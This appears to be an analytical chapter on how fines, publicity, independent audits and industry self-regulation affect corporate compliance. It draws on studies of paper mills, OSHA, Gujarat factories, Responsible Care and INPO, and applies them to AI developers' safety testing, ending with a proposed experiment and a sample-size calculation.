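If companies learn from each other's penalties, a fine should also change behaviour at companies that did not pay it. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) looked for this effect at 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill had a permit limiting two common water pollutants and reported its discharges every month. About 2% of mills broke a limit in an average month, but 99 of the 217 did so at least once between 1988 and 1996.

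In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in that state. In the second year, it was still about 27% lower. In a state with ten mills and the average violation rate, this would mean about one violation in the first year instead of two or three. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, so a study of the fined mill alone would have missed most of the benefit.

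Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Officials had a lot of discretion and left most violations unpunished, so managers had to guess how likely a fine was. A fine at a neighbouring mill was recent evidence that the regulator was willing to punish.

The size of the fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A 1% larger fine reduced the probability of a violation by about 0.11%, so doubling the fine would have cut violations by only about 7%. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect, and one more inspection reduced violations far less than one more fine.

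The mills already reported their own violations every month, and their employees could go to prison for lying. The authorities therefore usually knew about a breach, but managers doubted whether they would punish it. When an AI company shortens a test, the authorities may never find out, so this evidence does not show that AI regulators need few inspectors.

This estimate is less secure than the one from California because the authorities did not choose at random when to impose fines. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for each mill's general record and for lasting differences between states, but a state that started fining mills may have become stricter in other ways at the same time. Only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines for these pollutants. Mills could also have responded to a fine by hiding their violations, although they reported similar compliance after a fine whether or not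 an inspector was present.

Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, studied paper mills in the 1980s and found that those owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. The leading AI developers are very large, so they too might respond little to routine inspections. But they are also much richer than paper companies, and could ignore a fine that would have worried a mill's owner.

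*Enforcement spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) considers how a fine can affect competitors through the market as well as through the regulator's reputation. If a penalty forces one mill to slow production, a competitor in another state could win its customers and pollute more as it expands. Likewise, an order to withdraw one developer's model would be a warning to its rivals, but also a chance to take its customers if they launched quickly. The warning would be weakest for a rival outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

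### Publicity for violators

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about companies that broke its rules. It issued them for fines of $40,000 or more and sent them to local media and trade publications, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably behaved about as badly as one fined $39,000, but only the first would get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

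Publicity about safety violations at one workplace led others to comply substantially more and to have fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Publicity cannot replace inspections, however, because OSHA can only announce a violation that it has already found and penalised.

Companies complied more after press releases told them that somebody had broken the rule, whereas people in the traffic-light experiments were more likely to break the rule after seeing someone else do so. The likely reason is that the violators in the press releases had paid a large fine and lost some of their reputation, while those in the experiments went unpunished. The language models in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment likewise complied more after news of a fine and less after news that a violator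 had gone unpunished.

A regulator that names an AI company for skipping tests might therefore avoid setting a bad example if it also reports the penalty.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers, not because of pressure from competitors or a larger fine. In an article about the research, the American Economic Association cautions that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective. AI companies might be more exposed to this kind of pressure than most employers, because their researchers are hard to replace and journalists follow the industry closely. The effect would depend on whether researchers were willing to leave over a skipped test.

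### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to have an outside audit every year. The factories hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around two cities to the new system for two years.

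According to Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently making up readings.

This happened even though the written rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

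The new system changed four things:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Payment | By the factory, about 24,000 rupees | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

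Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

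Of the field studies, this one comes closest to changing Becker's p without changing F. Both groups faced the same legal penalties, but the regulator became more likely to learn the truth. A change in peer norms probably doesn't explain the result, because both groups operated in the same two areas and could hear the same news about other factories.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each supports the others. Without checks, a factory could still have bribed better-paid auditors. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business if factories had continued to choose them.

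Experience in Gujarat suggests that letting AI developers choose their own auditors, as Illinois will, is a serious weakness. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in the AI industry, because few organisations have the expertise and a developer may not want to show its secrets to an auditor that also works for a rival.

An auditor's work would also be harder to repeat at an AI company. In Gujarat, the second team typically sampled the same chimney or waste pipe about ten days after the auditor. A second evaluator could rerun a standard capability test on an AI model, but would need the company's internal records to find out whether staff had spent four weeks or one on red-teaming.

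### A code with no penalties

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and during the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The main trade association required all its members to adopt the programme's ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

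*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes how much freedom the chemical industry's Responsible Care program left its members. A company had to work on reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. The industry association had never expelled a company for failing to comply, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of sanctions was partly due to competition law, which often limits the penalties that companies in an industry can impose on each other. AI companies that write their own safety frameworks have similar freedom.

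The chemical industry's Responsible Care program created peer pressure among its members. The industry association that ran it held thousands of meetings a year where companies could compare their progress, and it regarded embarrassment in front of other executives as its most effective tool. If such peer sanctions were enough, members should have improved faster than other chemical companies.

King and Lenox tested this with ten years of emissions reports from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products. Companies that joined the programme were already dirtier than average, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, there was no reliable difference in how fast the two groups improved.

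The industry's toxic emissions nearly halved over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if it had done no better than companies that had made no pledge. The same problem could arise if AI companies reported progress on their own pledges without comparing it with that of companies outside the pledge.

Later studies disagree about the programme's value, partly because they measured different things. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a longer period and statistical methods designed to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied serious accidents. The association made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*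 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined whether this helped.

| Study | Plants and years | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions of members and non-members | Members improved more slowly, or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Toxic pollution of members and non-members | 15.9% higher among members |
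| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents at members and non-members | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 member plants, or 0.66 fewer by another method |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Accidents before and after compulsory certification | No reliable change |

The same code therefore seems to have increased pollution while reducing accidents. Self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and appears on the evening news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Even a manager who did not care about the code would have had reason to follow other members' advice on preventing explosions. If so, Responsible Care was good at spreading useful knowledge but poor at getting companies to make sacrifices.

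The size of the reduction in accidents is uncertain, since one method gives an effect more than four times as large as the other. If the explanation is right, AI companies would be expected to readily copy safety work that prevents embarrassing product failures, and to be slower to copy expensive tests that mainly benefit the public.

The certification result was disappointing because King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would let the programme fulfil its promise. It need not conflict with the result from Gujarat, where auditors measured emissions directly and a bad report could lead a regulator to close the factory. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest benefit from certification could have gone undetected.

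### Peer review with a regulator behind it

The nuclear industry's code appears to have worked better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and assess their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

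*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses INPO to argue that AI companies could develop a strong safety culture before the law requires one. It recommends tax credits, government contracts and public honours for safe developers. INPO spread professional norms before regulators wrote them into rules, but the nuclear industry already had a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO twice showed the Commission its assessment of a member. The Commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

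Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A manager who ignored INPO's engineers risked regulatory action as well as their disapproval. The institute's success shows that peers can help a regulator by noticing problems earlier and understanding them better, while the regulator makes a threat that peers cannot. It is not evidence that peer review works without sanctions.

INPO also benefited from government regulation that reduced economic competition between nuclear companies. A plant that closed for repairs was therefore less likely to lose its customers to another. AI companies lack this protection, so a developer that stopped to repeat its tests could lose business within weeks.

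Arbel's other example is an OSHA programme that awards a flag to workplaces with good safety management. Their injury rates are around 50% below the industry average, which he takes as evidence that prestige works. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply and qualify, so many of them would have had few injuries even without the flag. The California inspections reduced injuries by only 9%, but that figure is far better evidence of cause and effect because the workplaces were chosen at random.

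### What competitors learn from a public fine

A mill manager who hears that a neighbouring mill has paid a fine learns at least three things. The authority is willing to punish violations, which raises the expected penalty. The neighbour broke its limit, which weakens the descriptive norm. Officials, and perhaps the local public, disapprove, which strengthens the injunctive norm. Shimshack and Ward measured the combined effect of all three, so their 64% figure does not measure deterrence alone.

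They found that formal warnings had no detectable effect on compliance, which suggests that the prospect of paying was important. Other mills can learn from a warning, as from a fine, that one of them broke the rules and that the authority disapproves, but a warning has no direct cost to the offender. If concern for approval had been the main influence, warnings should have improved compliance at least a little. However, managers may simply have heard less about warnings than about fines.

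Johnson's result shows that publicity helps when the fine is held roughly constant. But every press release described both a violation and its punishment, so the publicity could have worked by making other employers expect a fine, fear their workers' reaction, or see violations as less acceptable.

A regulator could separate the influence of sanctions from that of peer norms by randomly assigning companies to three groups. It could tell the first group that an unnamed competitor had paid a fine, without describing the breach, tell the second what share of companies had passed their latest inspection, and tell the third both facts. Surveys before and after would show whether managers' beliefs about punishment or about their peers had changed. This would be easy to arrange with thousands of factories, but the few leading AI developers would quickly find out what the others had been told.

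### Which conditions AI companies share

A penalty could be more influential among AI developers because there are so few of them. OSHA needed press releases because a factory owner might otherwise never hear about a fine in the next town. If California won a case against one leading AI developer, every other developer's lawyers would probably read the judgment that day.

AI companies also share a reputation, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one company did more harm to others, and that this harm decreased once the industry had formed a self-regulatory body. A shared reputation gives careful developers a reason to pressure careless ones, but it can also tempt them to protect the industry's image instead. Together with the emissions studies, this result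 suggests that Responsible Care made the public less inclined to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, even though members were not becoming cleaner any faster.

A shared reputation also encourages free riding. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that failures of self-regulation often hurt the whole industry. If six developers benefit equally from public trust, one that spends $10 million on extra testing to preserve it recovers its money only if the testing preserves at least $60 million of value across all six.

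AI differs most from the paper industry in its standards. A paper mill's permit limited how much pollution it could discharge, and a laboratory could check whether the mill had complied. Nobody has an equally settled measure of how much testing makes an AI model safe enough. This makes a breach harder to prove and weakens the effect of a penalty on other developers. A company that reads about a rival's fine for exceeding a numerical limit knows what to avoid, but if the fine is for "inadequate" testing, it may not know how much testing would have been adequate.

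AI regulators also have almost no enforcement history, so their first decisions could change developers' expectations a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers see a 20% chance that a new regulator is strict and will punish half of all breaches, and an 80% chance that it is lax and will punish one in 20. They would put the chance that a breach is punished at 14%. They should raise this to about 37% if the regulator punishes the first known breach, and lower it to about 10% if it doesn't. A second penalty would raise the estimate only from 37% to 48%, because developers would already think the regulator was probably strict.

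The first penalty could therefore do a lot to establish a regulator's reputation, as fines did for the authorities supervising paper mills, but it could not make up for a maximum fine as low as SB-53's.

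## How far the experiments apply to AI companies

The traffic-light experiments varied both beliefs and penalties, but the participants were individuals with at most a dollar to lose. Anyone who uses these experiments to predict what an AI company would do relies on five premises:

1. A company with a board, lawyers and investors chooses much as an individual does over a small sum.
2. A penalty in a game works like a real fine.
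3. Companies can see what their rivals do, as players can.
4. Breaking the rule does comparable harm.
5. People who respond to a rival are following a norm, not reacting to competition.

All five are at least partly false for AI companies. Some of the differences should only change the size of an effect, but others could reverse it.

### Individuals, professionals and companies

Release decisions usually pass through a group. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed mostly laboratory research and concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts, and are less influenced by social considerations. Standard theory predicts that nobody waits at the experimenters' red light, so a team would probably wait less often than individuals did and care less about what others thought. If so, the experiments exaggerate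 the strength of peer norms in a company relative to penalties.

Business experience, unlike deciding in a group, doesn't seem to make people behave more as economic theory predicts. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, cite a review of 13 studies that compared professionals with students in standard laboratory games. The professionals behaved more as the theory predicts in only one of them.

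Chief executives can also misjudge what a threat will achieve. In *Trust and Trustworthiness Among CEOs*, Fehr and List (2004) had Costa Rican executives and students play a game in which one person entrusts money to another and hopes to get some back. In one version, the first player could threaten to penalise a partner who returned too little. About 60% of the executives and 80% of the students made the threat, although doing so substantially reduced their own earnings.

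Larger sums do change behaviour, though not always. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes experiments in which people could share money with a stranger. When the sum rose from $10 to $100, the typical gift fell from 40% to 20% of the total. Another study found no visible difference between $10 and $40. People are also less willing to reject an insultingly small share of a large total, because they would give up more money. Peer sanctions may weaken for the same reason. A developer might refuse to work with a careless rival on a minor project but not on one worth millions.

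The stakes in these experiments were all far smaller than the $77 million that a two-week delay could cost a large developer. The best reply to this objection is that nobody inside the company personally gains or loses that much. A safety researcher's salary hardly depends on two weeks' sales, and they may care a great deal what colleagues elsewhere think. How much the company behaves like a calculating group probably depends on who makes the final decision.

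### Fines in games and fines in court

Participants in the traffic-light task knew the exact chance of punishment, lost money immediately if punished, and could not appeal. A company can contest a fine for years. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

Delay and negotiation can remove most of a penalty's deterrent effect. Suppose a developer faces a 50% chance of a $600 million fine, an expected penalty of $300 million. If it would pay four years later and can earn 20% a year in the meantime, the expected penalty is worth about $145 million today. If its lawyers usually settle for half, that falls to $72 million. This is less than the $77 million gain from skipping, so the penalty would no longer deter the company, even though the original $300 million was almost four times the gain.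 Insurance could reduce the penalty further where the law allows companies to insure against fines, although an insurer might raise the premium after a breach.

Participants in the experiments bore the consequences of their own choices, but someone who shortens a safety test at an AI company may not. Shareholders bear most of a company's fine, and the manager responsible may have left by the time a court rules.

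Real penalties include legal costs, bad publicity and sometimes an order to withdraw the product, none of which the traffic-light task had. Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills suggests that real fines can deter even when most violations go unpunished. It is much harder to say which real fine matches the task's 90% chance of losing everything, because no developer faces a penalty that severe and that likely under current AI law.

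### What rivals can see

Fernández Domingos and Han let players watch their rival's every move, whereas AI companies see little of each other's testing.

People often behave well only when others can check. Levitt and List describe an experiment by List with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though nothing obliged them to. At a real card show, where they did not know anyone was studying them, the pattern largely disappeared. Dealers supplied high quality only when buyers could have the card's quality verified and might come back. Outsiders can similarly check whether an AI company published a safety report on time, but they would find it harder to check whether it ran a private test for the full four weeks.

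Role-playing games about AI give some idea of what secrecy might hide. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included experts in the field, and teams could keep their actions secret. The facilitators recalled that teams playing technology companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. If real companies did this, a manager who judged rivals by their public statements would overestimate their caution. A manager who judged them by the speed of their launches could underestimate it.

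Peer norms work through beliefs, though, so experiments that set those beliefs directly, as the traffic-light experiments did, can still be informative. Suppose the share of rivals running full tests fell from 90% to 40%, but managers thought it had fallen by only 20 percentage points. If compliance dropped by roughly 3 points for every 10-point fall in what managers believed the share to be, in line with the traffic-light results, a company's own compliance would drop by 6 points instead of 15. Secrecy would make managers' beliefs follow rivals' behaviour less closely, but managers wouldn't necessarily respond less to what they believed. They might also give less weight to a rumour about a rival than participants gave to a percentage they had no reason to doubt.

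### Who is harmed

Neither the traffic-light task nor the AI race put outsiders in danger, but an unsafe AI model could injure people who never used it. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limitation in their own study.

In Levitt and List's simple model, a person's satisfaction with a choice is the sum of its effect on their wealth and how morally right or wrong it feels. A choice feels more wrong the more it harms others, the stronger the norm against it and the more closely the person is watched. If the model is right, experiments in which breaking a rule harms no one should underestimate how often people comply when breaking one could cause a disaster.

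People sometimes show less restraint outside a laboratory than in it. Levitt and List cite a study in which students were very reluctant to impose costs on one another in a laboratory game. When researchers took others from the same student population to eat at a restaurant under similar incentives, the students showed no sign of cooperating. Managers may also find the harm from an AI model easier to discount than a companion's restaurant bill, because the harm is uncertain and would mostly fall on strangers. It is therefore unclear whether the risk of real harm would make companies more or less careful than the participants in the experiments.

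The possibility of harm to outsiders creates another reason to respond to rivals. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a manager may reason that releasing a second adds little risk, as in OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases. A manager could reason this way without wanting to conform or fearing lost sales. The race experiment could not produce this motive because each player's choice affected only their own safety.

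### Norms or competition

The traffic-light experiments meet the fifth premise quite well, because other people's choices had no effect on a participant's earnings. The race experiment does not, because copying a rival's Unsafe move increased a participant's earnings. An AI company has both normative and competitive reasons to copy its rivals, but adding the effect of the norm from one experiment to the effect of competition from the other may not give their combined effect.

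Adding them would work only if competition left the norm unchanged, and there is reason to doubt this. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which people's willingness to cooperate in the same game depended greatly on whether researchers called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Managers who think of a launch as part of a race may feel less bound by what other developers approve of, even if the money at stake stays the same.

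Laboratory experiments can still distinguish between reasons for following others. Kessler and Vesterlund describe research on why people give more to a charity after someone else has made a large donation. Participants gave one after another, with the quality of the cause known in some groups and uncertain in others. Early gifts increased later ones only when the quality was uncertain, apparently because followers treated a large gift as evidence that the cause was good.

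The same method could test whether managers like Northlake's copy a rival's shorter test because they treat it as information. Researchers would give some of the managers solid evidence of what testers find in the weeks the rival skips.

### Guesswork, exploratory results and simulated people

Participants know that someone is studying them, and many try to do what the researcher seems to want. In one experiment that Levitt and List describe, 46% of people gave a stranger at least $3 out of $10. When the researchers could not tell who gave what, only 16% gave that much, although two other studies cast doubt on this result. In the traffic-light task, the experimenters wrote the rule, so some participants may have waited to please them.

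This would inflate the overall level of compliance without necessarily affecting the difference between two groups. But Gächter and colleagues measured beliefs and penalties differently. Each person in the belief experiments answered for every level of compliance and could easily guess that the researchers expected the answers to change. In the penalty experiment, each person saw only one version. This difference could partly explain why beliefs appeared to have a larger effect than penalties. However, participants who watched real peers varied their behaviour about as much as those who answered the questions, so guesswork is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

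Results found by searching the data also need a second test. In the preregistered analysis of the race experiment, participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival had about half the usual odds of doing so again. In the main analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in another way, this effect is small and unreliable. The experiment's best-known finding, that players copy a rival's Unsafe move, also comes from the main analysis, so a new experiment should confirm it before anyone bases policy on it.

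Even a result from a planned experiment may shrink when others repeat it. An influential study by Falk and Kosfeld found that people worked less willingly for someone who imposed a minimum on them. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated it three times with 364 participants from student subject pools. Their results largely conflicted with the original, and the drop in willingness they found was mostly small. If the effect varies this much between groups of students, nobody can assume it is the same size among AI executives.

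Language models are an even less certain substitute for executives. Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as a replacement for human participants. They cite earlier work in which models reproduced the general findings of three of four human experiments but gave unnaturally accurate answers in the fourth. They also cite simulated markets in which models used a narrower range of strategies than people do.

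A simulation of AI companies would be seriously flawed if the simulated managers varied too little. A few unusually committed developers can stop a collapse in compliance partway, but simulated managers who were all alike might all stop complying at the same point. Models are more useful for finding confusing instructions before an experiment with people begins.

### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most laboratory experiments can only be expected to predict the direction of an effect elsewhere, not its size. They draw on a framework by Falk and Heckman, in which an outcome Y depends on many causes:

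Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The size of the effect in the experiments carries over to AI companies only if a given increase in the share of rivals that a company believes comply always changes its own compliance by the same amount, regardless of the starting share or the other causes of compliance. For the direction to carry over, believing that more rivals comply must never reduce a company's own compliance, whatever the other causes are.

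The traffic-light results already fail the stricter test, because the strong penalty made people depend less on their peers. A figure for peer influence measured without a penalty therefore cannot be applied to a company that faces one.

Gächter and colleagues concluded that incentives mattered less than social expectations. That conclusion compares the sizes of two effects, so it is among the results least likely to carry over to AI companies.

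The finding most likely to hold at AI companies is that compliance rises when skipping a safety test would probably bring a penalty larger than the gain. The traffic-light task supports this for individuals, and evidence from mills and factories supports the broader claim that effective enforcement raises compliance. Unpunished violations by peers are also fairly likely to lower compliance at AI companies, because norms, competition and doubts about the value of testing would all push a company toward skipping tests, but no field study of companies has isolated this effect. A small fine could raise or lower compliance. After such fines were introduced, more parents were late in Haifa and fewer were late in Asnières.

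The direction of an effect can also reverse when people outside the laboratory have an option that participants lacked. Kessler and Vesterlund describe charity auctions in which even losing bidders pay. These auctions raised more money than other methods in the laboratory, where everyone had to take part, but less in real fundraising, because many potential donors stayed away.

Compliance games give participants a fixed rule, but an AI company can respond to a heavy penalty by promising less. An experiment on AI companies should let participants do the same.

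### An experiment that would separate the drivers

Researchers could recruit people who work in AI and put them in teams of three, with one person each responsible for safety, product and legal matters. Each team would run a fictional developer whose framework promises four weeks of dangerous-capability tests. Each week of testing the team skipped would increase its real earnings, but an unsafe release might cancel a donation to charity.

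The researchers would randomly assign each team one of two messages about its peers and, independently, one of two penalties:

| | Most earlier teams ran the full tests | Most earlier teams cut them short |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Group A | Group B |
| Likely penalty, larger than the gain | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of information about peers, and comparing C and D with A and B would show the effect of the penalty. The messages could describe real groups of teams from earlier sessions, so the researchers would not have to lie. A computer would impose the penalty at a stated rate, so that teams would not treat the penalty as a sign of how many others cheat.

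Each team's sales would depend only on its own launch date, so a team could not lose customers to a faster rival by testing for longer. Other teams could receive the same messages in a market where faster rivals did take their customers. The extra response in the second market would measure competitive pressure.

Afterwards, teams would say how likely they thought punishment was and what they thought their peers approved of. Their answers would show whether a message about peers had also changed beliefs about enforcement, as the news about the Austin office may have done in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. The preregistered main outcome would be whether a team ran all four weeks. In some later sessions, the researchers could let teams rewrite the framework before deciding.

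The four groups would also show whether a penalty changes the strength of the norm. In the experiment reported in Fuster and Meier's *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives* (2010), participants could contribute to a common fund and punish those who did not. When the experimenters added private rewards for contributing, people punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher. A fine might weaken peer sanctions in the same way, but to test this, the teams would need a way to penalise one another.

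### How many teams it would take

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of independent decision-makers they need in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of compliance. This gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Three people who decide together count as one decision-maker, so the experiment would need 770 teams and 2,310 people. The same 770 teams could test both the message and the penalty, because each team receives one version of each.

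Detecting an interaction, such as a penalty that makes the message about peers less effective, takes many more teams because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four groups. The figures below assume compliance of around 50% or 60% in each group.

| Effect to detect | Teams in total | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rises from 50% to 70% | 182 | 546 |
| Compliance rises from 50% to 60% | 770 | 2,310 |
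| The penalty changes the effect of the message by 10 points | About 3,100 | About 9,200 |
| The penalty changes the effect of the message by 5 points | About 12,300 | About 36,900 |

Researchers could plausibly recruit enough AI practitioners to detect a 20-point effect, but hardly enough to measure a small interaction.

Real AI companies could not supply such a sample. If all twelve companies with safety frameworks took part, six in each of two groups, a difference in compliance would be statistically significant only if one group had at least five more compliant companies than the other. Recruiting many teams from each company would not solve this, because teams at the same company share managers and habits. Studying sixty teams at one developer could reveal a lot about that developer but very little about the other eleven.
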